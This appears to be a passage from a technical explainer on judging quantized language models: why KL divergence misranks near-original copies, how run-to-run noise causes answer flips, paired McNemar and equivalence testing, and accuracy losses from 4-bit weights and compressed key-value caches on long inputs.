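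Token flips scale with the square root of KL divergence. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the copy gives them 54% and 46%, total variation is 0.01 and KL divergence is about 0.0002. If the copy gives them 53% and 47% instead, total variation doubles to 0.02, but KL divergence quadruples to about 0.0008. A drop in KL divergence can therefore overstate the drop in token flips. Quantization-aware training of Gemma 3 in Q4_0 cut KL divergence to 29–57% of its level after post-training quantization, but cut token flips only to 55–77% of theirs.

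KL figures from different texts are also hard to compare. The number of token flips for a given square root of KL varied fourfold between combinations of model and text, mainly because a few tokens with very large changes can dominate the KL average. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were scored on the same text, KL divergence ranked them wrongly in 0.2% of cases. When the models and texts differed, it ranked them wrongly in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. The ratio near one is an empirical pattern with exceptions, such as Mistral-Nemo on code, where the median was 0.91.

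A quantized model's next-token probabilities can differ greatly from the original's while few of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested five small models in llama.cpp formats. The Q4_0 copy of Teuken-7B lost 0.2 points on PIQA and 4.84% of its answers flipped, yet the total variation distance between its next-token probabilities and the original's at the end of the prompt was 0.56. PIQA scores whole answer options, so a model can shift probability among possible opening words and still rank the options as before. Qamar and colleagues note that such distances do not establish correctness or safety.

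Software can also miscalculate KL divergence, especially when a copy is very close to its original. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, examined the standard routines in PyTorch, a library used in much AI research. When two distributions nearly coincide, those routines subtract nearly equal rounded numbers, and the rounding error can be larger than the true result. For two 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with KL calculated in 16-bit numbers, the usual function returned a mean that was 19.0% too low for GPTQ and 4.4% too low for plain rounding. It returned negative values, which are impossible for KL, for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens respectively. With another common setting it returned exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for proof of a perfect copy.

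Higher precision alone does not always solve the problem. Yang and colleagues removed the error with a different formula that uses the model's raw scores instead of the rounded probabilities the software computes from them.

### Whether a closer copy is a better one

Running benchmarks on every quantized version of a model takes a lot of computing, so many people choose between versions by KL divergence. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 28 GGUF versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. It compared KL divergence on Wikipedia text with an average score from tests of skills including coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use.

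The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence and the average score. A value of −1 would mean that a closer copy always scored higher, and 0 would mean that closeness had no consistent relation to the score.

| Copies | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Near the original | 0.00 (17 copies) | −0.24 (16 copies) |
| Further away | −0.80 (11 copies) | −0.94 (25 copies) |

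KL divergence identified badly damaged copies well but did not reliably rank the copies that most users would choose between. Results were similar for 14 variants of the measurement, including perplexity and the share of matching top tokens. Nikolić and colleagues computed KL with llama.cpp, so the PyTorch fault does not explain the unreliable ranking.

Their explanation starts from the two kinds of flip. Let N be the number of questions, let "volume" be the total number of flips, and let f be the fraction of flips that are gains. Gains then number f × volume and losses (1 − f) × volume, and subtracting the losses from the gains leaves volume × (2f − 1). So

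score_copy = score_original + volume × (2f − 1) / N

In the opening example, volume is 98 and f is 48/98, or 0.49. The last term is 98 × (−0.0204) / 1,000 = −0.002, which lowers the score from 80.0% to 79.8%. If gains made up 40% of the same 98 flips, the score would fall by 2.0 points. If they made up exactly 50%, the score would stay the same however many flips there were.

KL divergence mainly tracks the number of flips. Among the near-original copies, its correlation with that number was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, while its correlation with f was weak (−0.14 and −0.41). In copies further from the original, flips are both more numerous and more often harmful, which is why KL divergence predicts scores there. A low flip rate is still informative because a score can't change by more than the flip rate. If 1% of answers flip, accuracy on that test is within 1 percentage point of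 the original's.

Felicio reports that two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence from the original, 0.10, and nearly the same rate of token flips on GSM8K. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

The finding that KL divergence and score are uncorrelated among near-original copies is less certain than it may appear, because there are so few copies. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The researchers also set the boundary of the near-original group where the correlation was not statistically significant, so the result is partly built into the definition. As a check, they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score. The correlations were again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23, but scores in any such group vary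 so little that there is little for KL divergence to predict.

All four researchers work at ByteShape, a company whose own quantized models account for 18 of the 69 copies. In the near-original Qwen group, ByteShape's two copies have the highest KL divergence, and one of them has the best score. The finding that KL divergence is a poor guide therefore favours the company's products. The paper lists every copy's results, and leaving those two out changes the correlation from about zero to about −0.28. That is still weak, and close to the Devstral result, which includes no ByteShape copies in the near-original group, so the broad conclusion holds without the company's models.

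Helcig and colleagues find a closer link between KL divergence and accuracy. Across seven models, accuracy falls roughly in line with rising KL divergence, even for copies close to the original, and they use that relation to decide how many bits a copy needs. The two results may be compatible. Accuracy can follow KL divergence as one method removes more bits, yet the trend may be too weak to rank finished copies from different publishers whose scores differ by a point or two.

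KL divergence was no better on single questions. Nikolić and colleagues paired one quantized Qwen model with each of five others on a coding test and looked at the problems that only one of the pair solved. The model with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it in 42–49% of cases, slightly worse than chance. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a model can depart from the original's wording and still write working code.

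### When changed answers matter

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be enough if a user cares only about the total number of correct answers and the benchmark resembles the real task. A flip on a question where the original was nearly guessing has little effect on average. Flips matter more when someone depends on particular answers, such as a company that has checked a model's replies to a fixed set of customer questions or stored its outputs for reuse. If it switches to a copy with a 9.8% flip rate, the 50 newly wrong answers need attention even if 48 others have become correct.

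Exact agreement also matters directly in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts tokens and the larger model keeps those it agrees with. If the larger model always picks its most probable token, every token flip in the draft causes a rejection. In Felicio's tests with real serving software, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and about 18–22% on code.

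A quantized reward model can choose different solutions from its original even when their average scores are nearly the same. Shewale and colleagues had original and quantized reward models each pick the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Across six pairs, the chosen solution changed on 14.6–65.7% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 2.6–9.6%, because different solutions often reach the same answer. The quantized model that lost only 0.03 points on the standard test chose a different solution on 34.5% of problems. These changes would rarely affect someone who needs only the final answer, but they would change the data for anyone training another model on the chosen solutions.

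The harm was greater when the candidates included persuasive wrong solutions. With plain 4-bit rounding, the reward models with fewer than 8 billion weights in one family made 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones, while an 8-billion-weight model showed no clear effect. In a second family, plain rounding was again harmful but NF4 had the opposite effect, so whether quantization helps or harms depends on the method as well as the task.

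Flips may also be a sign of worse long, open-ended answers. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to 80 two-part prompts on a ten-point scale. The original Llama-2-70B chat scored 7.43, while its quantized copies scored 6.80 to 7.23, even though their MMLU accuracy was within 1 point of the original's. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower grades. Some copies of the smaller models scored above their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. Kurtić and colleagues later found no clear loss on 500 chat prompts for copies of Llama 3.1, which suggests that well-made copies of newer models need not show such a decline.

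Anyone who can run both models on their own prompts can count the flips directly. Felicio recommends this over any distance measure because it takes no more work and needs no conversion. The count needs a baseline because some answers flip even without compression.

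## Separating real loss from evaluation noise

An unmodified model also changes some of its answers when someone runs the same test twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured how many answers change in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They ran the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 25,282 questions of Open LLM Leaderboard V2, with the model always choosing the most probable token. They used vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on eight H100 GPUs. Then they repeated the run once with the same command and three more times, each with one change to the hardware or software.

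| Change from the first run | Flips (%) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40 | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73 | +0.14 |
| Transformers software instead of vLLM | 2.76 | +0.08 |

In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from the mathematics test, where 6.6% of answers flipped. The other three came from IFEval, and the four multiple-choice tests had none. This is probably because a written solution has many more tokens at which the text can diverge.

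### Why an unchanged model changes its answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and the total is still 1 after adding 0.0027.

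GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch, the group of requests the server handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs. The arithmetic can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but users of a shared server don't control which batch their request joins. The number and type of GPUs also affect the order of additions.

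These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead and the two answers differed from that point on.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, diverged. With 32-bit arithmetic, 2.2% did. The standard deviation of the model's BF16 accuracy across the 12 settings was 1.0 point on MATH500 and 9.2 points on AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The two models that were not trained to reason at length varied by less than 2 points on both tests.

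Evaluators can remove much of this variation, but doing so can take more memory and time. Running entirely in 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. vLLM has a mode that makes the output independent of the batch, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that may reduce speed. Even then, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

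With repeatable software, no answers would flip between reruns, as in Kaya's tests. But a quantized copy would still flip some answers where the original model's top choices were nearly tied, whether or not the copy was worse.

### Why a fixed flip threshold fails

Kübler and colleagues used their results to check a rule based on a remark by Dutta and colleagues, that a flip rate of at least 5% indicates a degraded copy. None of the four reruns reached 5% overall. On the mathematics test alone, however, the rule would classify the unchanged model as degraded when it was rerun, moved to one GPU or moved to A100s, with flip rates of 6.6% to 7.4%.

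The rule also treats very different copies alike. An FP8 copy of the 8B model flipped 8.71% of answers, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. The original model with an FP8 key-value cache flipped 9.03%, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. The flip rates are almost the same, but losses clearly outnumber gains only in the second case. An INT8 copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed the rule with 4.18% flips, although it lost 0.61 points and chance is very unlikely to explain that loss.

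A flip rate also depends on the choice of questions. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The model got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions either right every time or wrong every time. Removing those questions raised the flip rate of the same 4-bit copy from 20.6% to 31.1%. The shorter test was still useful for finding losses, because it kept 86% of the copy's flips with little more than half the questions.

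### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Kübler and colleagues instead ask whether the flips lean towards losses. They use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same subjects. The test ignores every question on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If the copy is as accurate as the original, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, and n = b + c, the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in n tosses:

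p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A small p-value means that an equally accurate copy would rarely produce so many losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, with 50 losses and 48 gains, p is 0.46, so there is no sign of a real loss.

The FP8 cache result is very different. Of the 25,282 questions, 2,283 (9.03%) flipped. There were 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, and the difference of 199 questions accounts for the 0.79-point drop. If losses and gains were equally likely, the expected number of losses would be 1,141.5, with a standard deviation of √2,283 / 2, or about 23.9. The actual number is 99.5 higher, which is more than four standard deviations (p = 0.000017).

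A software fault forced the researchers to run the mathematics test for the FP8 cache on one GPU, while the original ran on eight. This complicates the result because that test accounted for 101 of the 199 net losses. Without it, there were 793 losses and 695 gains (p ≈ 0.006), which is still evidence of a loss, though weaker.

The test needs the result for each question from both models. With only the two scores, an analyst might treat them as independent, as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. For two models with accuracy a and a flip rate of f on N questions, the standard error of the difference between the scores is then

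- √(2a(1 − a) / N) if the scores are treated as independent
- √(f / N) if the analyst compares the models question by question

Both formulas assume that the two models are equally accurate. With a at 50% and f at 10%, the first formula gives a value √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the second. The first value is too large because both models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes.

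For the INT8 copy of the 70B model, the independent formula gives a standard error of 0.49 points, so a drop of 0.61 points looks like chance (p about 0.11). The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.14 points and a p-value of 0.000013 for the same drop. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the independent formula across 40 pairs of models. The reduction grows as the two models agree on more questions.

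### Which copies lost accuracy

The study covers 13 compressed versions of four models, and Red Hat AI published most of these versions. Kübler and colleagues calculated three p-values for each version, one from all the questions pooled together, one from a test for a large drop on a single task, and one from combining the tasks' separate p-values. They count a loss as statistically significant if any of the three is below 0.05. In the table, "fixed" means the publisher sets the scales for rounding activations in advance, and "dynamic" means the software computes them as it runs.

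| Model | Copy | Drop (points) | Losses / gains | Smallest p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | W4A16 | 1.73 | 1,816 / 1,378 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
| | FP8, fixed | −0.04 | 1,095 / 1,106 | 0.28 | No |
| | FP8, dynamic | 0.05 | 964 / 952 | 0.40 | No |
| | INT8 (W8A8) | 0.02 | 946 / 941 | 0.20 | No |
| | W8A16 | 0.11 | 577 / 549 | 0.013 | Yes |
| | FP8 cache | 0.79 | 1,241 / 1,042 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
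| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | W4A16 | 39.46 | 9,383 / 1,380 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
| | FP8, dynamic | 0.20 | 346 / 306 | 0.061 | No |
| | INT8 (W8A8) | 0.61 | 485 / 362 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
| | FP8 cache | 0.29 | 453 / 395 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | FP8, dynamic | 0.09 | 875 / 853 | 0.31 | No |
| | W4A16 | 0.87 | 1,454 / 1,235 | < 0.0001 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Pruned and distilled | 2.59 | 2,981 / 2,325 | < 0.0001 | Yes |

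All three W4A16 copies showed significant losses, while none of the four copies with FP8 weights and activations did. That fits the earlier Llama results, which were more favourable to FP8 than to INT4. Knowing only that a copy is 8-bit is a weak guide, since INT8 showed no significant loss on the 8B model but did on the 70B.

Two of the flags are doubtful. Thirteen copies with three p-values each give 39 chances of a false alarm. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 39, lowering the threshold to about 0.0013. At that threshold, the W8A16 copy of the 8B model and the FP8 cache on the 70B model are no longer flagged. The W8A16 flag comes mostly from GPQA, with 17 losses and 4 gains. The INT8 copy also rounds the activations, yet it shows no such imbalance on GPQA (27 losses and 24 gains), so chance is a plausible explanation for the W8A16 result.

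The pruned and distilled model has half its weights set to zero. Its 2.59-point drop combines a fall in mathematics from 19.0% to 12.7% with an 8-point rise on a set of multi-step puzzles. The comparison cannot separate the effect of pruning from that of distillation on either score.

### Losses that come from the software or the scoring

The W4A16 copy of the 70B model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, a far larger drop than 4-bit rounding normally causes. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same file in Transformers, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that vLLM probably had a bug. The test had correctly detected a loss, but the loss came from the combination of file and software. A user who ran that copy in that version of vLLM would still have got the bad answers.

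The FP8 cache may be a milder case. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, April 2026) describes an error in how the attention software added up FP8 products on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, the error cut a retrieval score from 91% to 13%, and a fix brought it back to 89%. The benchmark study used H100s and an earlier version of vLLM. The error grows with input length and the benchmark's prompts are far shorter, so it may have contributed little or nothing to the 0.79-point drop, but the published results are not enough to tell.

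Scoring can change a result even when the model's text stays the same. In a small check on one unquantized model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from each reply, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kübler and colleagues left mathematics out of their 70B comparison because a parsing mismatch gave even the original model a score close to zero. This reduced the comparison to 20,282 questions.

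The choice of calibration data also affects scores by chance. Singh made 4-bit copies of four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples from the same text collection, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. GPTQ copies of Llama-3.1-8B differed by up to 4.0 points on MMLU. McNemar's test can show that one copy is worse than its original, but judging the quantization method requires testing several copies made from different samples.

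### Why an unflagged copy may still be worse

A high p-value can mean that the test was too small. Suppose that on a 100-question test, a copy misses 13 questions that the original got right and correctly answers 7 that the original missed. Its score has dropped by 6 points, but p is 0.13, so the drop isn't flagged. To support a claim of parity, a developer has to show that the drop is smaller than an equivalence margin.

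The published figures allow such a calculation for the FP8 copy of the 8B model with fixed scales. It gained 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimated drop:

−0.04 + 1.645 × 0.19 ≈ 0.27 points

The unrounded counts give 0.26. This bound is calculated from Kübler and colleagues' figures, and they do not report it themselves. A true drop of more than about 0.27 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. This strongly supports a claim of parity on the average of these six benchmarks, run with this software, but not on other tasks.

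The bound is much looser for individual benchmarks. On mathematics, the same copy had 424 losses and 377 gains, a drop of 0.94 points. The same calculation rules out only drops above about 1.9 points there, and only drops above about 3.3 points on IFEval, which has 541 prompts. MMLU-Pro supplies nearly half of the questions, and the copy's small gain there offset much of the loss in mathematics.

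A copy can also be detectably worse and still fall within a reasonable margin. For the INT8 copy of the 70B model, the bound is 0.61 + 1.645 × 0.14, or about 0.84 points. The data show that this copy is worse than the original, but probably by less than 1 point.

Singh calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs. The requirement is that a 90% confidence interval for the difference fit entirely within a margin of m on either side of zero. If the two models are in fact equally accurate, the test has an 80% chance of showing it with about

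N = 6.18 × f / m²

questions, where f is again the flip rate. At a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, that is 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 1,855 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 7,420. Any real difference between the models raises it further.

The number of questions needed depends on how many answers flip, not on how hard the questions are. By Singh's figures, showing parity within 2 points at typical flip rates takes 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, which is harder. IFEval typically needs about 800 questions and has 541, so it will often be too small to support such a claim on its own.

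Developers often run reasoning models many times on a small test such as AIME and average the results, which reduces the noise from random token choices but does not remove all the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues warn against counting each repeat as a new question, because that can make a difference look far more certain than it is. They average each model's runs on each question, then randomly swap the two models' averages many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears. They applied this method to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with 24 runs per question on AIME 2025 and GPQA. An FP8 cache lowered the score by 0.16 points, which was not significant, while rerunning the original changed it by 0.47 points.

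Most public comparisons are too small to establish either that a quantized model matches its original or that it differs. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each pairing a quantized model with its original on one task, and tested them with an equivalence margin of 2 points. Among the 309 comparisons from Red Hat's Llama 3.1 copies, 17.2% showed equivalence, 6.1% showed a detectable difference and 77.7% showed neither, with a few showing both equivalence and a detectable difference. For the 1,398 comparisons of older community-made copies, the shares were 4.9%, 26.5% and 69.2%. Many of the individual tests are short, so pooling them, as Kübler and colleagues do, can show whether average performance changed even when the results for separate tasks are inconclusive.

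## Long inputs and the key-value cache

A 4-bit copy of a model can match the original on short inputs but perform much worse on long ones. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They also note that earlier studies of quantization rarely used inputs longer than 2,000 tokens.

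### How rounding error could grow with length

To choose its next token, a model computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token and compares it with a stored key for every earlier token. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average another set of stored numbers, the values. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache.

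A longer input splits the same total attention weight among more tokens, so an error of a given size can do more harm. Suppose the token holding the answer scores 12 and each of the other N − 1 tokens scores 0. The answer's weight is then e^12 / (e^12 + N − 1), which is 95% for 8,000 tokens and 56% for 128,000. If rounding lowers the answer's score to 11, the weights fall to 88% and 32%, a drop of 7 percentage points for the short input and 24 for the long one. Real scores are much messier, so this example shows only that such an effect is possible.

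Position encoding is another possible cause. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. In exact arithmetic, the attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, not their absolute positions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, shifted every position in a text by the same amount and found that Llama-2-7B's attention changed in BF16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The first token accounted for most of the change, which grew with input length up to 8K tokens, the longest they tried.

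Mekala and colleagues suggest this error as a possible cause of the losses they found. BF16 originals have the same error, so it could explain the losses only if it were worse in copies with rounded weights, and neither study measured whether it is.

The evidence is more direct for models stretched beyond their training length. YaRN and similar methods slow some of the rotations so that distant positions resemble ones the model saw in training. In *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) stretched Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, eightfold. With YaRN, perplexity stayed stable in the 16-bit version but rose sharply in the quantized copies. *Q-ROAR* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports only modest losses in quantized copies without stretching. The researchers argue that stretching produces more extreme activations, which low-bit formats handle badly,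 but this explanation rests mainly on theory.

Rounding the cache introduces an error that can compound. A layer that reads rounded keys and values produces a slightly wrong output. The next layer computes its own keys and values from that output, and the software rounds those too. *KVarN* (2026) measured this accumulated error in Qwen3-4B by rounding the cache block by block as the model processed a text. The paper's method had a smaller error than KIVI, an older cache method, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. These errors are in the model's internal numbers and may or may not lead to wrong answers.

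The best-established cause is the software error in FP8 sums described earlier. The error grew with input length because attention adds one product for every input token.

### Losses at 64K and 128K

Mekala and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B. They compared each BF16 original with five copies: FP8 (W8A8), GPTQ at 8 bits (W8A16), and GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 at 4 bits (W4A16). None of these formats rounds the cache. The roughly 9,700 test examples came from five sets:

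- **RULER** (900 examples) hides facts in long English texts and asks for one or more of them. Some of the answers are 32-character identifiers, which the model must reproduce exactly.
- **ONERULER** (7,800 examples) plants a fact in texts in 26 languages. In half of the examples the fact is missing, and the model must recognise that.
- **NoCha** (723 pairs) presents a true and a false claim about a book. The model must judge both correctly.
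- **FActScore** (100 biographies) and **CS4** (150 stories) test long answers instead of long inputs.

Averaged over all five, the two 8-bit formats lost under 1 point, AWQ lost 1.8, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. Losses on long inputs were larger. The table gives the predicted accuracy on RULER, in percent, for a model and task of average difficulty, calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression.

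| Length | BF16 | FP8 | GPTQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 64K | 77.9 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| 128K | 60.2 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At 128K tokens, all three 4-bit formats (AWQ, GPTQ and NF4) are significantly worse than BF16. At 64K, only GPTQ and NF4 are. Neither 8-bit format is significantly worse at either length, but FP8's gap of 5.5 points at 128K (p = 0.084) is too large to support a claim of parity. The FP8 copies also ran on H100 GPUs while everything else ran on A100s, and changing the GPU can alter answers by itself.

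The gaps in points widen partly because the 8K test is so easy. The original's odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.5 times those of the 4-bit GPTQ copy at 8K, but only 1.8 times at 128K. For the NF4 copy, that multiple rose from 2.1 to 3.2. Users will notice the lost points either way, but only NF4 clearly falls further behind the original at 128K than at 8K in both points and odds.

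Results varied greatly between models. On RULER at 64K and 128K, NF4 lowered scores by 30.7 points for Llama 8B, 29.7 for Qwen 7B and 15.7 for Qwen 32B, while 4-bit GPTQ lowered them by 21.2 for Llama 8B and 10.3 for Qwen 72B. On ONERULER, NF4 lowered Llama 70B's score by 59 points (66 in an appendix) but raised Qwen 72B's by 0.6. NF4 is the default 4-bit option in some widely used software, so users may get it without choosing it.

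Unlike the Llama models, the Qwen models needed YaRN to stretch their context windows for inputs above 32K tokens. Yet the two larger Qwen models stayed close to their originals on ONERULER, even at 4 bits. This suggests that stretching was not the main cause of the losses, since Qwen's losses should then have been larger than Llama's.

The 4-bit copies generally lost more outside English. In English, they lost 2.1 to 4.6 points on ONERULER. In other languages with plenty of online text, GPTQ lost 3.8 points and NF4 lost 14. In four languages with less online text (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil), AWQ lost 4.7 points and NF4 lost 8.4. Results for the 8-bit copies ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 1.3. Losses did not consistently depend on script or on how much text a language has online.

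The NF4 language result depends heavily on one model. NF4's average loss on ONERULER, weighted by the number of languages in each group, is about 13 points. Llama 70B's 59-point fall accounts for about 12 of those points, so the other four models lost only about 1 point each on average. The English figures are also less certain, because only one twenty-sixth of the examples are in English.

Average losses were smaller on NoCha, but the originals scored only about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some copies still scored far below their originals on books longer than 75K tokens. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 70B lost 13 points on these books, so even 8-bit quantization doesn't guarantee that a copy will match its original.

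On the biographies, the 4-bit copies scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower, mostly because more of their replies contained no checkable facts. For Llama 70B, NF4 raised the share of such replies from 29% to 52%. On the stories, FP8's instruction-following score fell significantly, by 1.8 points, while AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ did slightly better than BF16.

### Why Red Hat found smaller losses

Red Hat drew a much more favourable conclusion in *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?*, last updated in September 2025. Kurtić and other researchers from the earlier Llama 3.1 study ran nearly 200,000 RULER evaluations of the 8B and 70B models in FP8, INT8 and INT4, at six lengths from 4K to 128K. Average recovery was 99.2% for the 8B and 98.6% for the 70B. Most formats stayed above 99.5% at every length, but INT4 recovered only 85% (8B) and 88% (70B) at 128K.

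Red Hat calls recovery at 128K noisy because the originals score below 65 there. A low baseline magnifies small changes, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If an original scored 50, recovery of 85% to 88% would mean a loss of 6 to 7.5 points. If the team divided its evaluations evenly, each combination of model, version and length had about 4,000. Even if 30% of answers flipped, the standard error would be only √(0.3 / 4,000), or 0.9 points. Red Hat's stronger argument is that even the originals are unsuitable for use at 128K by RULER's own criteria.

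Both studies used the same FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama 3.1, so differences between copies cannot explain the disagreement over those formats. But Mekala and colleagues also tested the Qwen models and NF4, which produced their worst results.

The two teams also averaged differently. Red Hat averaged over six context lengths, four of them 32K or shorter, while the RULER losses that Mekala and colleagues report for each model cover only 64K and 128K. If a copy recovers 99.5% of the original's score at five lengths and 85% at the sixth, its mean recovery is still 97.1%. Averaging that result with those of two 8-bit formats that recover 99.5% raises the mean to 98.7%.

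Length and averaging do not explain the whole gap between the two results. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of the 8B model lost an average of 21.2 points in Mekala and colleagues' RULER tests. If it lost almost nothing at 64K, as Red Hat found, it must have lost about 42 points at 128K. Red Hat's 85% recovery at that length means a loss of less than 10 points. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the remaining gap. Mekala and colleagues used three retrieval tasks that require exact answers, while Red Hat also included question answering, following chains of references and combining information from across the text.

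### Caches at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Neither study compressed the cache, although at 128K tokens and beyond it often takes up most of the GPU's memory. An 8-bit cache usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Kübler and colleagues tested vLLM's FP8 cache at its simplest settings, without calibration. They used MRCR, a difficult test of retrieval from long conversations, and combined each model's scores across input lengths. Llama-3.3-70B kept 97–98% of its original score on inputs up to 128K, and Qwen3.5-27B kept all of it up to 1 million tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept about 94% up to 256K with BF16 weights and 98% with FP8 weights. Kimi-K2.5 showed a small but consistent drop across lengths, which suggests a real loss. An FP8 cache had also caused a significant loss for Llama 8B on ordinary benchmarks.

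TurboQuant stores keys and values in fewer than 8 bits by rotating them before rounding, which spreads out unusually large numbers. Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested it on MRCR in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (May 2026). The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on inputs up to 256K tokens.

| Cache | Combined score (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 45.8 | 100 |
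| FP8 | 43.1 | 94 |
| 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 43.0 | 94 |
| 4-bit keys and values | 42.3 | 92 |
| 3-bit keys, 4-bit values | 33.5 | 73 |
| 3-bit keys and values | 31.2 | 68 |

The researchers call the 4-bit version safe for long-context retrieval. Its 92% recovery is below the 99% standard that Helcig and colleagues use, although scores on this test vary considerably between runs. The 3-bit losses were concentrated between 128K and 256K tokens. Cutting only the keys from 4 bits to 3 lowered the score by 8.8 points. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-Quant* that keys are more sensitive because an error in a key changes an attention score before softmax, which can magnify the error, while errors in values partly average out.

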